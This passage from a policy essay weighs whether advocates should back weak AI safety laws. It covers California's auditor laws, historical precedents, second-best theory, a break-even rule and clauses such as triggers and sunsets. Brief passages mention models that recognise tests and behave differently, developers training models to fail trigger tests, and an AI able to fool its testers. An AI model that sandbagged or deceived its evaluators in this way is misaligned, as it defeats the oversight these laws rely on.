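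California removed a delayed audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025, then returned to auditing in 2026. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will decide which auditors have shown enough expertise to become "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). But if someone sues a developer over harm from its AI system, a court can take an audit into account, which gives developers some reason to pay for one. An earlier version would have gone further by creating a commission to publish minimum standards and more advanced safety standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California State Assembly.

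From 2029, AB 1405 will require auditors to register before selling audits of compliance with state AI law. To keep auditors independent, the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars them from auditing their own work or assigning anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the same developer in the previous 12 months. Certified accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

In Pahle and colleagues' terms, California is easing one barrier, the shortage of trustworthy auditors, before it tries to make audits compulsory. If legislators propose compulsory audits in 2029, opponents will find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to do them. But they could also argue that California already has a system for independent verification and doesn't need a compulsory one. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence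 Safety Risks* makes that argument easier by calling a voluntary scheme a "landmark law" that will help keep AI safe.

Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer is unlikely to leave a market that large to avoid an audit, so the strictest of the three laws may in practice set the national standard, unless Congress overrides it.

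### What helped weak rules become stronger

The first rules that led to stronger ones made it easier for someone to take the next step. Members of the Montreal Protocol could deepen the cuts by a two-thirds vote, whereas any of three governments could block a change to the nuclear test ban. The FDA could investigate a disaster and tell Congress exactly what power it had lacked. The 1976 chemicals law also gave the EPA work to do, but the agency could rarely get the evidence it needed to use its powers. New York's office, which can write rules, is therefore more promising than a duty to publish documents that no official has to read.

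The weak rules also differed in whether they left others free to go further. CFC manufacturers supported a treaty partly because they feared stricter American rules, and chemical companies accepted reform in 2016 partly because states were writing their own rules. The first cigarette labelling act removed that threat by barring stronger warnings.

It also matters whether powerful companies can make money under stricter rules. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, but a cigarette company had nothing comparable to sell to people who stopped smoking. Frontier developers are in between. They can still sell a model that has to be tested, though testing may delay its release, but they would have much less to gain under a rule that stopped them from building their most powerful systems.

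These differences are suggestive, but the cases come from a list of famous successes and failures whose outcomes were already known, which makes it easy to find a feature that seems to explain the outcome. Suppose that 80 of 100 weak laws created a specialist agency, and that 16 of those 80 later led to strong laws, as did 4 of the 20 without an agency. The success rate is 20 per cent in both groups, but someone who looked only at the 20 successes would see that 16 had an agency and might conclude that agencies matter. Nobody has compiled a full list of weak safety laws that could be used to check the features described here.

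How a case is classified also depends on when it is judged. In 1936 the Pure Food and Drug Act would have counted as stalled, because Congress had made only small changes in 30 years. The chemicals law would have counted as stalled in 2015 and as a slow stepping stone a year later. Legislators eventually revise most laws, so a stronger law that arrives decades later is poor evidence that the weak one helped. A similar delay would also be of little help with AI if powerful systems arrive within a few years.

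The state AI laws offer a fairer test because their outcomes are still unknown. New York's office starts work in 2027, Illinois's audits begin in 2028 and California's register of auditors opens by 2029. People who expect weak laws to lead to strong ones could predict that New York will use its rule-making power to require more than the act does, and that California will make audits compulsory once it has registered auditors. People who expect the opposite could predict that officials will cite the existing laws when they reject such proposals. If both sides write down their predictions and a deadline before 2027, neither can later cite only the states that support its view.

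## How to decide whether to support a flawed proposal

The advocate has to take a position on the transparency bill now, before she can see how the laws in New York, Illinois and California have turned out by 2029. She has to compare the bill with what would happen without it. Some people get this comparison wrong by measuring the bill against a perfect law that no legislature would pass, and others by assuming that any step towards that law must be an improvement.

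### Comparing a bill with perfection

In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Demsetz criticised economists who judged an existing institution inefficient because it fell short of an ideal one. He called this the "nirvana approach" and wanted economists to compare arrangements that were actually available. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes his names for three fallacies it encourages: "grass greener", "free lunch" and "people could be different". The advocate would commit all three if she assumed that government testers would do well because company testers do badly, that testing would delay nothing useful, and that senators would vote for it if they were better people.

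Salib saw a similar habit in critics of SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE bill. They objected that words like "unreasonable" were vague, that the state attorney general had too few staff, and that the fines were too small for large companies and too large for small ones. Salib accepted that these objections had some merit, but replied that people could raise similar ones against almost any law.

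The advocate has to judge her own proposal by the same standard. Imperfect legislators would write a testing law and an overstretched agency would administer it, so she should estimate the value of the law that Congress would actually pass. For 40 years, the EPA had the power to ban dangerous chemicals but hardly ever managed to use it.

### Why a step towards the ideal can make things worse

In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of the conditions for an ideal market can't be met, meeting another may make people better or worse off. Suppose a cement company has no competitors and pollutes heavily. Its high prices limit sales and therefore pollution. Breaking up the company brings the market closer to the ideal in one respect, but unless the government also taxes pollution, cheaper cement will lead to more pollution.

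An AI law could fail in the same way. Suppose an ideal law would give outside experts a copy of each new model to test and require them to protect it from theft. The testing adds 3 points of value. The extra copies make theft more likely, which subtracts 1 point with good security and 4 points without it. The full law is worth 2 points, but a law that requires the testing without the security makes things worse by 1 point.

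Wiens (2020), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, shows that the same mathematics can apply well beyond economics. But the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that the theorem assumes features whose effects depend on each other. If the benefits simply add up, the total value of a law with features *X*₁ to *Xₙ* is

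*V*₁(*X*₁) + *V*₂(*X*₂) + … + *Vₙ*(*Xₙ*).

If more of each feature is also always better, getting as close as possible to the ideal is a good strategy. Whistleblower protection is probably such a feature, because it helps regardless of what else the law contains.

More isn't always better, though. Suppose a proper test of a model takes 60 days but Congress will allow at most 20. A 20-day test might delay every release and find very little. If so, a two-day check for known problems would be better.

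Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, rejects some critics' reading of the theory as advice to do nothing until someone has worked out the best achievable policy. He agrees that governments should tax heavy polluters even without understanding all the side effects.

Lipsey does recommend inaction when a policymaker has no idea which direction is better. Under the usual assumptions, a small step the wrong way does more harm than a small step the right way does good. If the gain is 1 point, the loss is 2 points and the two are equally likely, the average result is a loss of half a point. This is a good argument against passing an AI law just to have done something. But legislators usually know enough about a safety rule to do better than a coin flip.

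*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues that AI rules will almost certainly target the wrong things and reduce effective safety work. For instance, a developer's safety staff might spend months on required checks for a trivial problem. The essay's stories show how this could happen, but not how often it would. They are a reason to ask how much staff time a particular rule would use, but a rather weak reason to oppose rules in general.

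### The break-even rule

Once the advocate has a realistic idea of both laws, she can compare them with a simple rule. Let *W* be the weak law's own benefit, *S* the benefit that a stronger law would add, and *d* the amount by which the weak law reduces the stronger one's chance of passing. The weak law is worth having if

*W* > *d* × *S*.

Suppose the transparency bill is worth 2 points and a testing law would add 10. The transparency bill is then worth having unless it cuts the testing law's chance of passing by more than 20 percentage points. In the earlier example of the state senate committee, the disclosure bill took the only hearing slot and cut the testing bill's chance from 40 per cent to 10. With these values, hearing the disclosure bill gains 2 points but loses an expected 3, so the committee would have done better to hear the testing bill.

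Nobody can measure *d* precisely, but it can't be larger than the chance the stronger law already had. If the advocate thinks a testing law has only a 15 per cent chance of passing, she can lose at most 1.5 points from the transparency bill, even if it reduces that chance to zero. She can support it without deciding whether weak laws block strong ones.

The rule can make a weak law look better than it is, because it counts the full 2 points even if a testing law passes. That is reasonable if the transparency law would start years earlier. But if a testing law would start just as soon and include the same transparency duties, the transparency bill helps only if the testing law doesn't pass. In that case, if the testing law has an even chance of passing without the bill, the break-even fall in that chance is 10 percentage points instead of 20.

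A weak law might also make a later law weaker without changing its chance of passing, as in the agenda-setter calculation. If the testing law still has a 50 per cent chance of passing but would add 8 points instead of 10, the advocate loses another point on average.

For a stepping stone, *d* is negative. If the transparency bill raises the testing law's chance by 10 percentage points, it is worth 3 points in total: 2 for its own benefit and 1 for making the testing law more likely. Even a bill worth only 0.2 points on its own may be worth passing, since raising the testing law's chance by 5 percentage points would bring its total to 0.7. If it lowered that chance by the same amount, it would do harm on balance.

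### What changes when time is short

If dangerous AI systems may arrive soon, the advocate has less time to recover from a mistake, but a stronger law also has less time to do any good. Suppose the transparency law adds 1 point of value a year, starting now. A testing law would add 5 points a year but couldn't take effect for three years. The table shows the transparency law's total value until dangerous systems arrive, depending on how it affects the chance of a testing law.

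| Years until dangerous systems arrive | Chance of testing falls by 30 points | Chance of testing unchanged | Chance of testing rises by 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| 15 | −3 | 15 | 33 |

With four years left, the transparency law is worth having even if it makes a testing law much less likely, because a testing law would be in force for only one year, but with 15 years left, that loss outweighs all the transparency law's benefits. Short timelines also weaken the case for stepping stones, which need time to lead to stronger measures.

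The table assumes that each year under a law does some good. But someone might think that only the rules in force on the day a dangerous system appears matter, and that transparency would be useless then. On this view, the transparency law's own benefit is close to zero, and only its effect on the chance of a stronger law counts. Dickens is close to this view. He expects that an AI capable of killing everyone could also fool its testers, so he sees only a small chance that even compulsory tests would catch the danger in time.

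### Opposing, endorsing and working for a bill

The advocate can oppose the transparency bill, endorse it, or spend scarce staff time on it. A bill can be worth endorsing but not worth the staff time, though people often treat these choices as a single decision.

Suppose the transparency bill is worth 2 points and cuts the chance of the testing law, worth 10 points, by 10 percentage points. The bill's net value is then 1 point. A six-month campaign that raised the bill's chance of passing from 70 to 80 per cent would be worth 0.1 points, while the same campaign for the testing law would be worth 0.2 if it raised that law's chance by only 2 percentage points. She should therefore endorse the bill but spend the six months on testing. If her campaign could instead raise the bill's chance from 40 to 70 per cent, it would be worth 0.3, and she should work on the bill.

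Opposing the bill makes sense only if it fails the break-even test or if the threat of opposition could improve it. Several groups that opposed the June 2026 draft objected to its freeze on state laws. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state laws. ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

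The July bill had a narrower ceiling, and by November Trahan was proposing a floor. The pressure may have helped, though the elections in between gave her party much more power. A group that makes such a threat also has to be willing to accept an improved version, or the bill's sponsors will have no reason to negotiate.

### Dickens and the people who disagree with him

Dickens would put extra effort into strong laws because he thinks weak ones probably can't prevent extinction and there may be little time left. He sees an enormous benefit in a strong law, and if *S* is 1,000 and *W* is still 2, the break-even fall is only 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can tell whether a transparency law changes the chance of a global ban by that much, or even in which direction, so it makes sense for him to spend little effort endorsing weak laws and to work directly on strong ones. He admits that his arguments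 are "far from definitive" and that people in policy jobs may have good reasons to choose differently.

He also distinguishes between weak laws by what they could contribute to a strong one. A ban would need regulators who know which companies can build advanced AI, so monitoring would be useful preparation. Tests for dangerous abilities could later determine when a developer has to shut a model down. He is less hopeful about incident reports, because a revealing incident may not happen before it is too late.

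Dickens describes export controls on AI chips as the closest thing to a free win, since they slow AI development abroad and reduce competitive pressure. A commenter on his essay argued that the controls damage the prospects for international cooperation on AI. If so, they could foreclose the global agreement that he most wants. The break-even fall in his case is so small that this risk deserves more attention than he gives it.

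Salib puts more weight on getting any reasonable law passed. Some people who are very worried about AI also welcome partial measures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligent AI, called the FRONTIER Act a "positive step" because it acknowledges that the most advanced AI needs dedicated oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

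*Treaties Regulations and Research Can Be Complements* questions whether advocates have to choose between national laws and treaties. It argues that one country's laws can't stop an international race to build more powerful AI, and that treaties are a poor way to deal with some other risks. If so, a national law and a treaty would solve different problems, which weakens the claim that a modest law makes a treaty unnecessary. But the two can still compete for the same campaigners' time.

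Beyond transparency, Brennan and colleagues want outright bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before release, limits on the personal data companies can use, and stronger action against monopolies. They object to disclosure rules that come with a ceiling, so a floor would meet a large part of their objection, but not all of it, because they also think a weak law can make the industry's existing behaviour look legitimate. Supporters could reduce that risk by saying plainly what the law leaves out, which worked in the carbon tax experiments.

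The case for holding out has become stronger since Salib wrote in June 2025. In November 2026, AI policy reporter Rebecca Kern said that Democrats could seek stronger safeguards in the next Congress instead of accepting the concessions negotiated in this one (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed one alternative, which would require AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every ten years. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns.

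Jayapal's proposal passes half of Salib's test, since anyone can now describe a stronger law. Its prospects of passing are much worse, because the president could veto it. If it would add 20 points but has a 5 per cent chance of passing, a weak law that blocked it would lose us at most 1 expected point (5 per cent of 20). That loss is too small to justify rejecting a weak law worth 2 points. The risk of blocking a more modest testing bill with better prospects might justify it.

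### Clauses that keep a stronger law possible

The advocate can sometimes avoid the choice by changing the bill. A floor would keep stronger state laws possible, but the bill could lose industry support. According to Keith, Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC has suggested offering some uniformity without a broad ceiling by having Congress match the strongest state protections and letting courts settle direct conflicts between state and federal rules. A strong enough federal law would leave states with less reason to write their own, but Congress would have to pass one.

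If she can't get a floor, she could ask for the ceiling to expire, but it matters a great deal what else would expire with it. In the June draft, the federal duties would have lapsed along with the freeze on state laws, as would the legal authority of the federal office meant to oversee developers. If Congress had done nothing, states would have regained their powers, but the federal protection would have ended before they could replace it. An office authorized for only three years may also struggle to hire good staff.

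Letting the ceiling expire while keeping the duties would be safer. Companies would then have to offer something to get the ceiling renewed, and the advocate could ask for testing. However, companies would probably concede less at the start in exchange for a temporary ceiling. An advantage of letting everything expire together is that both sides lose something if they fail to agree.

Scheduled reviews can keep a law from becoming outdated, if someone has to act on them. SB 53 makes a state agency recommend changes to the law's key definitions every year. ARI thinks this could work in California, where legislators pass hundreds of bills a year, but doubts that it would work in Congress, which can take years to update a law even when most members agree. ARI therefore wants a federal agency to have the power to change which developers and models the law covers and what they must report. But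 a later administration could use the same power to loosen the rules. Congress could allow the agency only to tighten them, but then nobody could easily remove a requirement that turned out to be useless.

Congress could also make a review's recommendations take effect unless it votes them down. It used a similar process to close military bases after 1990. An independent commission drew up a list of bases, and once the president had approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. This overcame members' tendency to protect bases in their own districts. With AI, the stricter rule would take effect if Congress did nothing, so companies would fight hard over who sat on the commission.

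A law can also tighten automatically when a stated event occurs. For example, the transparency bill could make outside testing compulsory once a government test shows that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a trigger can win support from people who disagree about the danger. Suppose a senator thinks compulsory testing would do the country 4 points of harm, but sees only a 10 per cent chance that the trigger will apply. He then expects the clause to do 0.4 points of harm. If the advocate thinks testing would do 10 points of good and sees a 60 per cent chance, she expects the clause to do 6 points of good.

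Triggers are easy to get wrong. Developers could train a model to do badly on the test that sets off the trigger, and some models may recognise a test and behave differently. A trigger based on reported incidents gives developers a reason to report fewer of them. Some triggers would also come too late, such as one that requires testing only after a catastrophe. Congress can repeal the clause before it applies, but only by a public vote, whereas Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause by rewriting its own policy.

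Finally, the bill should leave companies open to lawsuits even if they meet its requirements. If a developer can still be liable after following a weak law, it has a reason to do more than the law requires. But a company that followed every federal rule could still lose in court, and some developers will support a bill only if it protects them from that uncertainty. The threat of lawsuits also won't make companies careful enough to prevent the largest disasters, because a company worth $100 billion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage.

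The advocate is unlikely to get all these clauses, so she should start with the ones that require the smallest concessions from her opponents. A senator who thinks AI is safe can accept a trigger without giving up much. If the advocate insists on a floor, she may have to offer companies something in return, such as a single federal report that every state agrees to accept.
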